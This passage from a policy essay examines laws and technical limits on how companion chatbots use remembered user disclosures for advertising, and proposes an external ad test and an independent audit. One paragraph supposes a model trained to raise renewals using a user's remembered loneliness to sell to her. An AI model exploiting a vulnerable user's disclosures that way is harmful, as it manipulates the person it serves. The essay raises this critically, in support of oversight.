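California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Users who are injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It is debatable whether a general assistant meets the definition, since people use it for both spreadsheets and companionship. The law has no rule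 about what a chatbot may remember, or about using a remembered vulnerability to sell something.

Utah has the most direct rule on advertising. HB 452, in force since May 2025, forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots to use what a person types to decide which products to advertise to them. That would settle the question about the singles' cruise, but the law applies only to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. It also exempts ads for the chatbot itself, so a company that used Mara's loneliness to sell her a longer subscription might escape the ban.

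These laws give Mara's diagnosis strong protection in Europe and Washington but give her loneliness almost none anywhere, although a seller of companionship might value that disclosure most of the three.

### Who can check, and what a breach costs

A company can limit its own use of a record by promising to, giving users a setting, obeying a law, or building a system that makes such use technically difficult.

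| Limit | Example | Who can check that it works | What a breach costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Awan's statement that sensitive chats do not inform ads | Staff, and outsiders who test the product | Bad publicity, and possibly an FTC case for deception |
| Setting | Turning off past chats and memory for ads | The user can see the switch but not what happens behind it | Much the same as for a promise |
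| Law | Article 9 of the GDPR | Regulators and courts, which can demand internal records | Fines of up to 4% of turnover, if someone discovers the breach |
| Technical limit | Encryption with a key that only the user holds | Independent researchers, if the company publishes enough of the design | It would have to rebuild the system, which researchers might notice |

In the United States, the FTC can treat a company's broken promise as deception. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so a cautious company has a reason to write vague ones. OpenAI's lawyers may see little to gain from adding Awan's sentence to the ad policies, though it would help users a good deal by letting them hold the company to it.

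Technical limits depend least on a company's goodwill. For example, Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles some AI requests from Apple devices on servers that do not keep a request after answering it. Apple publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect, and a device sends data to a server only after verifying that it is running a published version. A similar design could store Mara's memories in encrypted form on her phone and release them only while the model is writing a reply. The company would then have no readable record to sell, lose in a bankruptcy or hand to a court.

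But the model would still have to read the note to use it. If the company had trained the model to increase renewals, encryption would not stop it from mentioning her quiet evenings. Technical limits work well against other people who want the record, but much less well against the assistant. They also make it harder to review conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI's trained reviewers can do this only because they can read the conversations.

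### Testing the promise about ads

Researchers outside OpenAI could test its rule by creating three groups of accounts in the United States, with memory and personalised ads switched on. In the first group, the invented user never mentions a death. In the second, the user writes about a husband's death in a conversation that is plainly about grief. In the third, the user mentions the death only in passing, while sorting out a bill. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask the same questions about holidays from every account and record the ads. They would decide beforehand which ads count as aimed at a bereaved or lonely person, such as those for singles' cruises.

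If these made up 5% of the ads in the first group, the researchers would need about 2,200 ads in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. SE Ranking received an ad on about 26% of its commercial prompts. At that rate, the researchers would have to send roughly 8,500 prompts per group. SE Ranking sent 50,000 in its test. The researchers would need to spread the prompts over hundreds of accounts, because ads shown to the same account are likely to be similar.

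A higher rate in the second group would contradict what Awan said. A higher rate only in the third would suggest that the filter works on sensitive chats but misses the same fact in ordinary ones. No difference between the groups would be reassuring about ads, though a small effect could still have gone undetected.

The test would reveal little about how the company sells its own subscriptions, because outsiders cannot see which offers it makes to whom, or why. An independent auditor would need access to the company's systems to check this. The auditor could rerun real decisions about ads, offers and recommendations with the note about distress removed, and count how often the result changed. Such access has a precedent, since the FTC's 2020 order already requires Meta to undergo an independent privacy assessment every two years. EPIC asked the FTC to publish whatever it finds about Meta's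 use of chats, and an auditor of memory should publish its findings too. The audit would also have to be repeated, because the rules change often.

The auditor should also report how much revenue the rule costs the company. If notes about grief and loneliness would have brought in a lot of money and the company still left them out, users would have good reason to trust it. A clean result would mean much less if the notes had been worth nothing to advertisers.
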